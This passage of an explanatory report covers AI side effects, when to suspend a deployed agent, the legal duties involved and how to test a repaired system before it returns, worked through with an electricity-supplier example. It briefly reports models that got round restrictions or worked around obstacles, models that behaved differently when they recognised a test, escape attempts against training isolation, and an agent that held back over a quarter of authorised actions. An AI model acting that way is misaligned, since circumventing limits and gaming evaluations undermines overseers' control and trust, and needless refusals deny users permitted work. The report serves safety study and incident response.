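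When the agent could avoid the side effects, strict approval reduced them substantially after 500 queries. Corrections were efficient because each one gave the agent an acceptable action. Lenient approval reduced side effects less because mild ones remained. More demonstrations did not always reduce side effects further, but demonstrations were still better than no feedback.

The researchers also tested the box-pushing robot on maps with no clean route. The estimated slack on these maps was infinite, so they set it at 15 percent of the task's expected cost. Estimates on the other maps had typically fallen within that range. As the three-route example suggests, strict approval did worse on these maps than it had before.

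On maps where the system could avoid the side effect, raising the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the estimate tended to reduce the penalty and hardly affected task performance. Avoiding harm may affect performance more on a real road where the only dry route takes ten minutes longer.

Shaping also worked well. The designer needed at most five sample routes to find a change that removed the side effects of pushing the box without altering the robot's plan. In a larger driving world with potholes, a designer who could try every available change eliminated the side effects after seeing ten sample routes, while a designer limited to four changes only reduced them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also simulated up to 300 cars at once. With that many cars, feedback would be impractical because somebody would have to supervise each one, but a single change to a road can help them all.

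These results show that the methods work when their assumptions hold. The researchers chose the maps, the penalties and the available changes, and they assumed that people respond promptly and accurately. They acknowledge that real people are slow and make mistakes.

Later tests on language-model agents tried the simpler remedy of telling the agent in advance what to leave alone. Qu and colleagues tested statements of consent, and ClawsBench tested general safety rules, with mixed results. Both experiments are much closer to real work than a grid world, but neither measured how much performance a user would have to give up for a given reduction in harm.

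SteerBench-Work comes closer to measuring this. Its models let through very few unsafe actions but held back more than a quarter of the authorised ones. The delay from such caution might be acceptable for an agent that pays invoices, where a wrong payment costs much more than a short delay, but few people would accept it from an agent that sorts their email.

### When safety must come first

Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, because the method puts the task first. Suppose the 10-step route would seriously injure someone and carried a penalty of one million. With a slack of 2, the robot would still take that route, because the two safer routes would exceed the slack and the planner would never consider them. The slack limits the loss in performance but not the harm. A weighted sum would at least avoid this mistake,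 since a large enough penalty would outweigh any number of steps.

For safety-critical side effects, the researchers expect that the agent would have to put avoiding harm before its task. In the example, a robot with these priorities would take the 16-step route however impatient its user was. It would consider the number of steps only when choosing between equally safe routes.

An agent that always puts avoiding harm ahead of its task will do nothing if every route causes some harm and doing nothing counts as harmless. That may be right when the alternative is an injury, but a robot should not refuse to cross a room because it might leave dust on the carpet.

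Some methods deliberately stop the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent starts by treating everything it is unsure about as off limits. If it can find a plan within these limits, it follows that plan. If not, it asks a person which things it may change. A 2020 extension determines whether side effects are unavoidable and stops the agent if they are. This approach suits grave harms, but not settings where people expect the agent to finish its task while keeping the damage low.

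Stopping can also cause harm. The Waymo that stalled at a puddle in Austin blocked the traffic behind it, and a software agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave both copies unusable. A designer who relies on stopping therefore has to specify a safe way to stop, such as pulling over first or restoring the original database.

The framework that Saisubramanian and colleagues use allows more than two objectives, so a designer could combine the two orders. The agent would avoid grave harm first, then do its task, and then use some slack to reduce minor side effects. A delivery robot would never risk hitting a child to save time, but it could take a slightly dirtier route if the clean one were much longer.

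This arrangement depends on the designer knowing which harms are grave before the agent causes them. An agent can dirty a few rugs and learn from feedback that people dislike it, but nobody should let it learn about collisions by causing them. If a grave side effect emerges only after deployment, the arrangement does not protect against it until the operator has suspended the system and the designer has revised its objectives.

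## Deciding whether to suspend

A safety-critical grade is a strong reason to suspend a system, but the operator also has to consider what will happen if the system keeps running or stops. Five questions help. Is the harm continuing? Could the next event be much worse? Can someone detect the harm and undo it in time? Would a lesser restriction, such as disabling one function, be enough? What would the people who rely on the system lose if it stopped?

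This order puts the urgent questions ahead of those that take longer to answer. An operator who begins with the cost of stopping may spend a day estimating lost revenue while the system keeps harming people.

### From continuing harm to the cost of stopping

In an invented example, an electricity supplier uses an AI agent to handle requests from customers who are moving house. The agent opens and closes accounts, corrects addresses and sends final bills. Very occasionally, when it closes one customer's account, it also cuts off a neighbour's power.

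Reconnecting the neighbour ends the harm to that person, but the agent is still closing accounts in the same way. The supplier has to check whether anyone else is without power and whether the agent could repeat the mistake. If the supplier can't tell, a short pause is a sensible precaution. If the service is worth $30,000 a day, an hour's pause costs about $1,250.

Drug companies pause clinical trials for the same reason. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, cites COVID-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused when participants fell ill, even though the product might not have been the cause. Restarting a trial is harder, because an independent safety board first investigates and makes a recommendation, which regulators then review. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in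 five countries to continue one of its trials. An operator who pauses an AI system should likewise expect restarting it to take longer than stopping it.

The next event may do much more harm than the last. If the first neighbour was away on holiday, the power cut did almost no harm, but another neighbour may depend on an electric breathing machine. The supplier can check which customers have medical equipment at home and whether the agent can reach their accounts. If the agent can reach them, the supplier should act on the harm likely to follow, as with any near miss.

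Someone can undo the harm only if detecting and repairing it takes less time than the harm takes to become permanent. Suppose a clinic's vaccine refrigerator stays cold for four hours without power. If an alarm alerts the supplier within five minutes and staff can reconnect the clinic in ten, the vaccines are safe. If the supplier learns of the power cut only when the clinic opens 12 hours later, reconnecting it won't save the vaccines. A better alarm could therefore turn a safety-critical side effect into a mild one without any change to the agent.

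If the supplier switches off the agent and nobody else handles the requests, families may move into homes without electricity. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries, shutting down a model could cause deaths or significant economic harm. They recommend that developers and their customers agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The supplier's lost revenue also counts, but it should be listed separately from harm to customers, since the supplier may be tempted to present one as the other.

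Suspending a system usually causes more disruption as more people come to rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models more deeply integrated into other services.

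### Restrictions short of suspension

Operators are more likely to overlook a significant side effect if, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note, the only remedy is to remove the product and develop a new version. Restricting the system is a cheaper way to respond.

*Deployment Corrections* sorts the possible measures into five types. O'Brien and colleagues had catastrophic risks in mind, such as several million deaths, but the same measures can reduce lesser harms. The last column applies them to the electricity supplier.

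| Type | What a developer can do | For the electricity supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or keep access only for an approved list | Stop accepting requests from landlords who close many accounts at once |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests, actions, users or applications | Allow at most 20 closures an hour |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs, reset sessions or limit autonomy | Let the agent prepare a closure but not carry it out |
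| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications or limit the use of other tools | Exclude buildings with clinics or medical equipment |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it or forbid its return without independent review | Give every request to staff |

Developers can combine these measures, and the right combination depends on how the harm arises. A cap on closures would limit the damage if the agent started cutting off dozens of homes, because staff would have time to notice, but it would not protect the one clinic that loses its vaccines. Excluding buildings with clinics would protect the vaccines but not the other neighbours.

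A restriction works only if it leaves no other way for the harm to happen. O'Brien and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a company raises the number of requests users may make per hour, and some users build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the second, people trick a model into giving out dangerous information. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

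The agent might also disconnect a neighbour while correcting an address, even if the supplier has told it not to close accounts. Removing its permission to disconnect anyone is more reliable than an instruction, especially since Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tended to work around obstacles.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps if a recent change caused the harm. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers resolved 15.2 percent of the incidents it examined by rollback, 8.9 percent by reversing a software update and 6.3 percent by reversing a change of settings. These were failures of cloud services, so the percentages may not apply to side effects. If the electricity agent has cut off neighbours since its launch, every earlier version probably has the same fault.

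An operator can also block a single action and let the system continue. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses this option for automated monitors, which watch an AI system and flag suspicious behaviour. The operator can replace a flagged action with a harmless one or hand control to a safer, less capable agent. For example, if a self-driving car is heading for a wall, something else has to take over the steering.

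The same paper warns that automatic shutdown would require a monitor whose alarms are almost never false, because shutdown is so disruptive. Suppose a monitor checks all 10,000 of the agent's daily tasks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000. If a neighbour really loses power once every five days and the monitor always detects it, five out of six alarms are false. Shutting down at every alarm would stop the service more than once a day on average. Holding the flagged closure until a person has reviewed it would cause very little disruption.

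All these measures require control over access to the system, so a developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't enforce most of them, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Even companies with control may lack suitable procedures. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four vendors partly provide documented ways to limit the rate of use, suspend a customer, retire a model version or close the platform. Several of its examples concern retiring a model with advance notice, which helps little when people are already being harmed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls for standard, tested playbooks that cover when to revoke access or roll back a model.

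### Comparing the costs

To compare its options, the supplier can calculate the side effect's expected cost per day. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and cuts off a neighbour's power in 1 of every 50,000. That causes an average of 0.2 outages a day, or one every five days. The service is worth $30,000 a day to the supplier and its customers, compared with having no service.

If each event costs $20,000, perhaps because a shop loses its frozen stock, the side effect costs 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000 a day. The service is worth far more than this, so it can continue. If the neighbours include factories and clinics, and the average event costs $1 million, the side effect costs $200,000 a day, and the agent can't keep running unchanged.

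The supplier could stop the agent from closing accounts and have staff close them instead. Suppose this costs $2,000 a day and removes 95 percent of the harm. If each event costs $1 million, $10,000 a day of harm remains, so the total is $12,000 a day, $18,000 less than the cost of suspending the agent.

| Average cost of an event | Keep running unchanged | Disable closures | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
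| $20,000 | $4,000 a day | $2,200 a day | $30,000 a day |
| $1 million | $200,000 a day | $12,000 a day | $30,000 a day |
| $5 million | $1 million a day | $52,000 a day | $30,000 a day |

Disabling closures is the cheapest choice even when an event costs only $20,000. So even if the supplier is right that the agent doesn't need suspending, it could still be wrong to run it unchanged. Suspension becomes cheaper than running the agent unchanged when an event costs more than $150,000, and cheaper than disabling closures above $2.8 million.

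The restriction also has to work as well as the supplier expects. If it removed only 80 percent of the harm from million-dollar events, $40,000 a day would remain, and suspension would be cheaper. The break-even point is 86 percent. Until the supplier finds the cause of the power cuts, it has no good way to tell whether the restriction removes 80 percent of the harm or 95 percent.

The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of suspension. It assumes suspension prevents all the harm, although staff who take over may also cut off the wrong home. It also treats every day of suspension as equally harmful. Customers can probably wait a day or two for a final bill, but after two months some will have serious problems. If safety requires redesigning the agent's objectives, the suspension has to last through the redesign and the evaluation, which Saisubramanian and colleagues expect to be very expensive.

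### How little one event reveals

The rate of 1 in 50,000 may be based on very little evidence. Suppose the agent handled 50,000 requests in its first five days, and the supplier reviews them and finds one wrongful disconnection. The best single estimate is then 1 in 50,000, but chance has a large effect on a count this small, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher.

If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing *k* of them:

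P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

λ (lambda) is the number of events expected in the period, and e is about 2.718. When one event has been observed, the exact 95 percent interval leaves out values of λ that would make that observation too surprising. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing one or more events is only 2.5 percent, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 0.03. At the upper limit, the chance of seeing one event or none is only 2.5 percent, so e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 5.6.

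After a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2 million requests to 1 in 9,000. The daily costs vary just as widely.

| | Lower limit | Best estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 per event, agent unchanged | $100 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| $1 million per event, agent unchanged | $5,000 | $200,000 | $1.1 million |
| $1 million per event, closures disabled | $2,300 | $12,000 | $58,000 |
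| Agent suspended | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If an event costs $20,000, the supplier can be fairly confident that suspension is unnecessary, because even the upper limit is below $30,000 a day. If an event costs $1 million, one observation isn't enough to decide, because disabling closures is cheapest at the best estimate but suspension is cheapest at the upper limit.

Disabling closures instead of suspending the agent wastes about $28,000 a day if the rate is at its upper limit, and suspending the agent wastes about the same amount if the rate is at its lower limit. However, the supplier can resume a service that it stopped unnecessarily, while nobody can reverse a death. This is a good reason for caution after a single grave event, at least until the supplier knows more.

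To learn more about the event rate, the supplier should search its existing records for missed cases and replay old requests in a copy of the system that isn't connected to anyone's power, rather than wait for more events. Ten events in 500,000 requests would narrow the range to between about 1 in 104,000 and 1 in 27,000, but collecting them would take about 50 days and cut off power to ten homes or businesses.

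Finding the cause can make the statistics unnecessary. If the agent confuses flats that share a meter number, the supplier can count those flats and protect them. The interval is also unreliable if the rate is not constant, for example because a software update introduced the fault on the fourth day. Its upper limit is correct only if the supplier chose the five-day period beforehand. If the supplier had instead stopped counting at the first event, the upper limit would be about 3.7.

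### Expected cost or a fixed threshold

There are two main positions on how to decide. One is to compare the expected losses from suspending the agent with those from keeping it running, as in the example. The other is to set a threshold in advance, such as suspending the agent after any event that could easily have killed someone.

The best argument for comparing expected costs is that it counts the harm of stopping. Suppose the supplier's staff cut off the wrong home in 1 of every 20,000 requests. Replacing the agent with staff would then raise wrongful disconnections from one every five days to one every two days. A wrongful disconnection matters just as much when a person makes the mistake, so a rule that required suspension after any wrongful disconnection would increase the harm to customers.

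Opponents object to putting a price on injuries. If the agent saves 10,000 customers a few minutes each, the total can outweigh a serious injury to one neighbour, who gets nothing in return. An operator can accept that this trade maximises total value and still reject it. Many people accept similar trade-offs in road safety spending, but those decisions usually involve some public accountability. The electricity supplier would decide privately and keep much of the benefit.

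Another, more practical objection is that estimates are uncertain, and a company under commercial pressure can choose the convenient ones. If each event costs $1 million and the rate is 1 in 50,000, the supplier should not run the agent unchanged. But if a manager argues that the rate is 1 in 400,000, the daily cost falls to $25,000, and the service appears to be worth keeping as it is. That rate is well within the 95 percent interval, so nobody can prove the manager wrong. A threshold based on what happened is harder to dispute.

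A threshold for suspension is of little use if it is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to "pause development when necessary" and, as a last resort, to remove a model from the market. It gives the company a score of 25 percent on this point because the company doesn't say precisely what would trigger either measure. Without a precise trigger, the company could decide afterwards that a pause was not necessary.

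O'Brien and colleagues give a more specific example for biological weapons, in which the threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone has used a model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism. If such evidence appears, the company calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to safety-critical users, while everyone else returns to the previous generation of the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that such measures depend on continuous logging and monitoring, since a threshold has no effect if nobody knows the system has crossed it.

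Fixed thresholds have their own faults. A rule such as "suspend after two events in a month" is much stricter for a service with a million users than for one with a thousand, even if both are equally safe per task. Staff may also avoid recording an event that would shut down their service. No list of thresholds covers every harm, so O'Brien and colleagues want people to be able to intervene even when the system has crossed none of them.

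A threshold is better for deciding whether to pause a system after a potentially fatal event, when there is little information and strong pressure to continue. Expected cost is more useful for choosing between restrictions, or for deciding how long to keep a system out of service once an investigation has produced better estimates. The threshold should include an exception for cases where stopping would predictably injure more people than continuing, but the operator should have to identify the people whom stopping would put at risk and explain why no fallback would protect them.

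Somebody also needs the authority to suspend the system. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling the Andon cord, and Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider sharing authority similarly. They also recommend automatic responses where people would be too slow. Shared authority will produce more unnecessary stops, but it makes it less likely that nobody acts on a warning overnight because an executive is asleep.

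Competition makes it harder to suspend a system, because a company that withdraws a product may lose customers to a less cautious rival. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to support responsible shutdowns.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on high-risk systems, which include systems used in employment, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. A general coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, even if it could delete a company's database.

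The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider, usually the developer, must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

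| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that suspects its system caused a death must report it at once, though the first report can be incomplete. The deadlines aren't based on severity, since providers have more time to report a death than a disruption of infrastructure. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

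The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A hurried repair could therefore break the law by destroying evidence. Suspending the system and preserving an unchanged copy avoids this problem.

Reporting an incident doesn't in itself stop the system, but Articles 20 and 26 can require that, even if no one has been harmed. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may endanger people's health,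 safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for its purpose.

These duties to correct or suspend don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

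The reporting duty is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, also delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether a provider can have a duty to report a high-risk system's incident before December 2027. Guidance might have clarified this. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a draft in September 2025, but the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in July 2026.

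The Omnibus also changes who can order a system off the market. If the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system and receives its serious-incident reports. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can order a withdrawal or recall after notifying the national authority concerned. To compel a company to comply, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover.

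The Omnibus sets a fixed rule for one kind of harm that doesn't allow trade-offs to be weighed. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems intended to create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans other systems that could foreseeably and reproducibly create such images, unless their providers have taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

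### Recalls in the United States

When a vehicle manufacturer learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety, American law gives the manufacturer five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The manufacturer must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. A defect is related to safety if the vehicle's design, construction or performance creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, the agency can investigate and order a recall.

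A recall can be necessary even if no one has been hurt, as Waymo's recall over flooded roads showed. Unlike a suspension, a vehicle recall usually lets owners keep driving until the repair, although manufacturers sometimes tell them not to when the danger is severe. For a self-driving fleet, the remedy may be a software update that takes minutes to install. States can stop a service directly, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permit.

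The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some AI software as medical devices, sorts recalls into three classes.

| Class | Likely effect of using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| II | Possible temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm to health is unlikely |

The FDA's recall classes combine the severity, reversibility and probability of harm in one grade. The FDA usually assigns the class after a company has begun a recall, so the class isn't used to decide whether a recall should happen. Even a Class I recall doesn't always remove a product from use, because the company may correct the device where it is. Separately, if there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to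 tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it.

Class II could include both software that often recommends the wrong cream, giving patients a harmless rash, and software with a remote chance of recommending a fatal dose. A hospital might reasonably keep using the first program with a warning but suspend the second until its developer had found the fault.

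## Testing a suspended system before it returns

An operator can bring a suspended system back once there is good evidence that the repair removed the harm without creating a new one. For a safety-critical side effect, the designers usually have to change the agent's objective, because the old objective would still put the task first even with a penalty and some slack added.

A new objective can change behaviour that had nothing to do with the fault. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that redesigning the reward function may make the agent worse at its task or introduce new risks, so they call for exhaustive evaluation before the agent returns to service. Suppose the electricity supplier's designers add a heavy penalty for cutting off an occupied home. The redesigned agent may avoid the penalty by rarely closing accounts, so customers who have moved out keep receiving bills. The agent would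 still pass a test that covered only the original complaint, because no neighbour loses power.

### Reproducing and repairing the failure

The supplier first needs to reproduce the failure in a disconnected copy of the system, using the same request, customer records and agent version. One replay without the failure proves little, because agents built on language models act partly at random. If the agent fails in 1 of 20 replays on average, the supplier needs 59 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. Unless the supplier has reproduced the failure, it can't tell whether a later test without the failure is due to a repair or to chance.

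The cause of a failure may lie outside the agent. If two flats share a meter number in the supplier's database, correcting the database may be safer than retraining the agent. After any repair, the supplier replays the original failure, tries variations on it, and repeats the tests of ordinary work, such as opening accounts and sending final bills.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence with an internal model built to work unattended for long periods. It had paused use of the model because the model had got round restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted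 actions, and OpenAI restored limited access.

The company gives no figures for the replays and notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour each time. It judged every action that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One was a near miss, a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. The low rating may still be right if nothing important was running there, but the time-out does not justify it.

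### The rule of three

Suppose the repaired agent has an unknown probability *p* of cutting off a neighbour on each request, and the requests are independent. The probability that it handles *n* requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

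n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 50,000, the supplier needs about 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 trials without a failure, or 15 days of requests at 10,000 a day. An agent that failed once in 50,000 requests on average would pass this test by luck 5 percent of the time.

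The test is less demanding than it looks, because 150,000 clean trials show only that the repaired agent's failure rate is below one in 50,000. That was the supplier's best estimate of the rate before the repair, though the interval around it was very wide. Showing a tenfold improvement on that estimate would take 1.5 million clean trials.

If the agent fails exactly once during the test, the supplier needs about 237,000 trials to support the same bound of 1 in 50,000. If the supplier changes the agent in response, it should start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. The supplier also has to disclose failed attempts, because an agent that still fails once in 50,000 requests has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests of 150,000 trials.

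Knowing the cause can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the fault affects only flats with shared meter numbers, which account for 1 in 500 requests, and the agent makes the mistake in 1 of 100 of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 50,000, but the supplier can test the shared meters alone, and 300 clean trials are enough if the fault has no other cause.

### *Driving to Safety*

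For failures as rare as road deaths, the amount of testing required becomes unmanageable. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, found that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The rule of three gives the same result for a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

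Other comparisons require even more miles, in some cases hundreds of billions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. A company whose car has killed someone has the same problem after a repair, and any substantial change to the software weakens the case for counting miles driven before the change.

Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which are more common, instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. These protect people inside the car more than pedestrians, though, and a self-driving car could crash less often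 but in deadlier ways. Crash counts are useful evidence about deaths only if the proportion of crashes that are fatal stays roughly the same.

### When clean trials mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Designers also build the simulators, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, and can leave out the same details that are missing from the agent's own model. If the supplier's simulated buildings each have one meter per flat, the agent will never confuse two flats in testing, however many requests it handles.

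The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the supplier reaches 150,000 trials by replaying 100 requests from each of 1,500 buildings, and the fault depends entirely on the building's records. If one request from a building succeeds, the other 99 will too, so the supplier has in effect run only 1,500 trials. The upper bound is then 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 50,000.

A third problem arises only with systems that can recognise a test. If the agent recognises half of the 150,000 trials as tests and is always careful in those, only 75,000 are informative, and the bound doubles to 1 in 25,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves with real customers, and running more won't help.

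Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study, published that November, that examined whether six models respected warnings. The researchers compared a safety test with roughly matching cases from real programming sessions. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real sessions.

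The models' success seemed to depend most on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trap. Sonnet 4.6 had made a similar mistake with the legal restriction in ClawsBench. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, likewise warns that an agent may neglect safety if it thinks it is being graded on the task, or refuse harmless work if it thinks it is being graded on safety.

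Other evidence suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. In *SayDo* (2026), where language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. This doesn't establish that suspicion made the model more careful, because an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. The paper found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode a model said it was in a simulated test and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

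An operator can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal activity is open to inspection. In all six, a simple measurement of that activity separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the internal measurement hardly predicted which answers did contain one. The test questions may have differed from the conversations in style, so the measurement doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests. Heidari and colleagues also note that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because it so often mentioned being tested.

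More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses anonymised conversations with an existing model to simulate the deployment of a new one. Signs of test recognition were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment tests than in real use, but the paper found that the rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times the real ones. The supplier could similarly replay real house moves, but it would have to make the simulated meters respond convincingly. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. A test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so an unchanged set of tests can become less useful over time.

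### Limits on what the system can do

When failures are too rare and too serious for trials to show that a system is safe enough, the operator can make the harm harder to cause. Suppose the supplier wants fewer than 1 wrongful disconnection in 500,000 requests. It can install a separate check that blocks any disconnection if the meter shows that someone is using power, instead of running 1.5 million trials of the agent. If the agent errs in at most 1 of 5,000 requests and the check misses at most 1 of 100 errors, the combined rate is at most 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 15,000 trials of the agent and 300 of the check, all without a failure.

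Multiplying the two failure rates works only if the agent and the check fail independently. If the check looks up the meter in the same faulty database as the agent, it will examine the wrong flat and approve the mistake. The supplier should test the agent and the check together on the hardest cases, including shared meters.

Limits also need to be tested by deliberate attempts to get around them, since a capable agent may look for a way to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company continuously uses teams of its strongest models to try to escape the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. This tests the isolation against the abilities it has to withstand, though failed attempts don't prove that escape is impossible.

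### Safety cases

Someone still has to decide whether the system is safe, given the trials, the limits and the remaining doubts. They can set out their reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses them as a way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough.

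The supplier's main claim might be that the agent can safely handle house moves in one region. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that shared meter numbers caused the outages, that the new check blocks a disconnection if a flat is in use, and that staff can restore power within ten minutes. Each needs evidence and a statement of what would prove it wrong. The claim about the check fails if a patient's breathing machine is switched off when the agent acts, so the supplier would need a separate protection for homes with medical equipment.

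In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases covering the training of its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as acknowledging that it will be challenging to make such cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system back in service, and they choose the claims and the evidence. A well-organised document may also inspire more confidence than its contents deserve. But an informal decision is subject to the same bias and gives outsiders less to examine, whereas a written argument lets reviewers challenge each claim separately.

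Outside review depends on what reviewers are allowed to see. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards, to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine safeguards. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

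### Returning in stages

A staged return exposes few people to whatever the tests missed. The supplier could first let the agent prepare every account closure and have staff check each one before carrying it out. In 15 days, this would provide 150,000 trials on real requests, and a mistake would cut off a neighbour only if staff failed to catch it. Robotaxis can similarly return with human drivers ready to take over, as Cruise's did in 2024.

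Next, the agent could close accounts itself for 500 requests a day. A month without a wrongful disconnection would cover only 15,000 requests and put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 5,000, so this stage can't rule out rare failures. But it does limit the damage, because at a true rate of 1 in 5,000 the supplier would expect three wrongful disconnections that month, compared with 60 at full volume.

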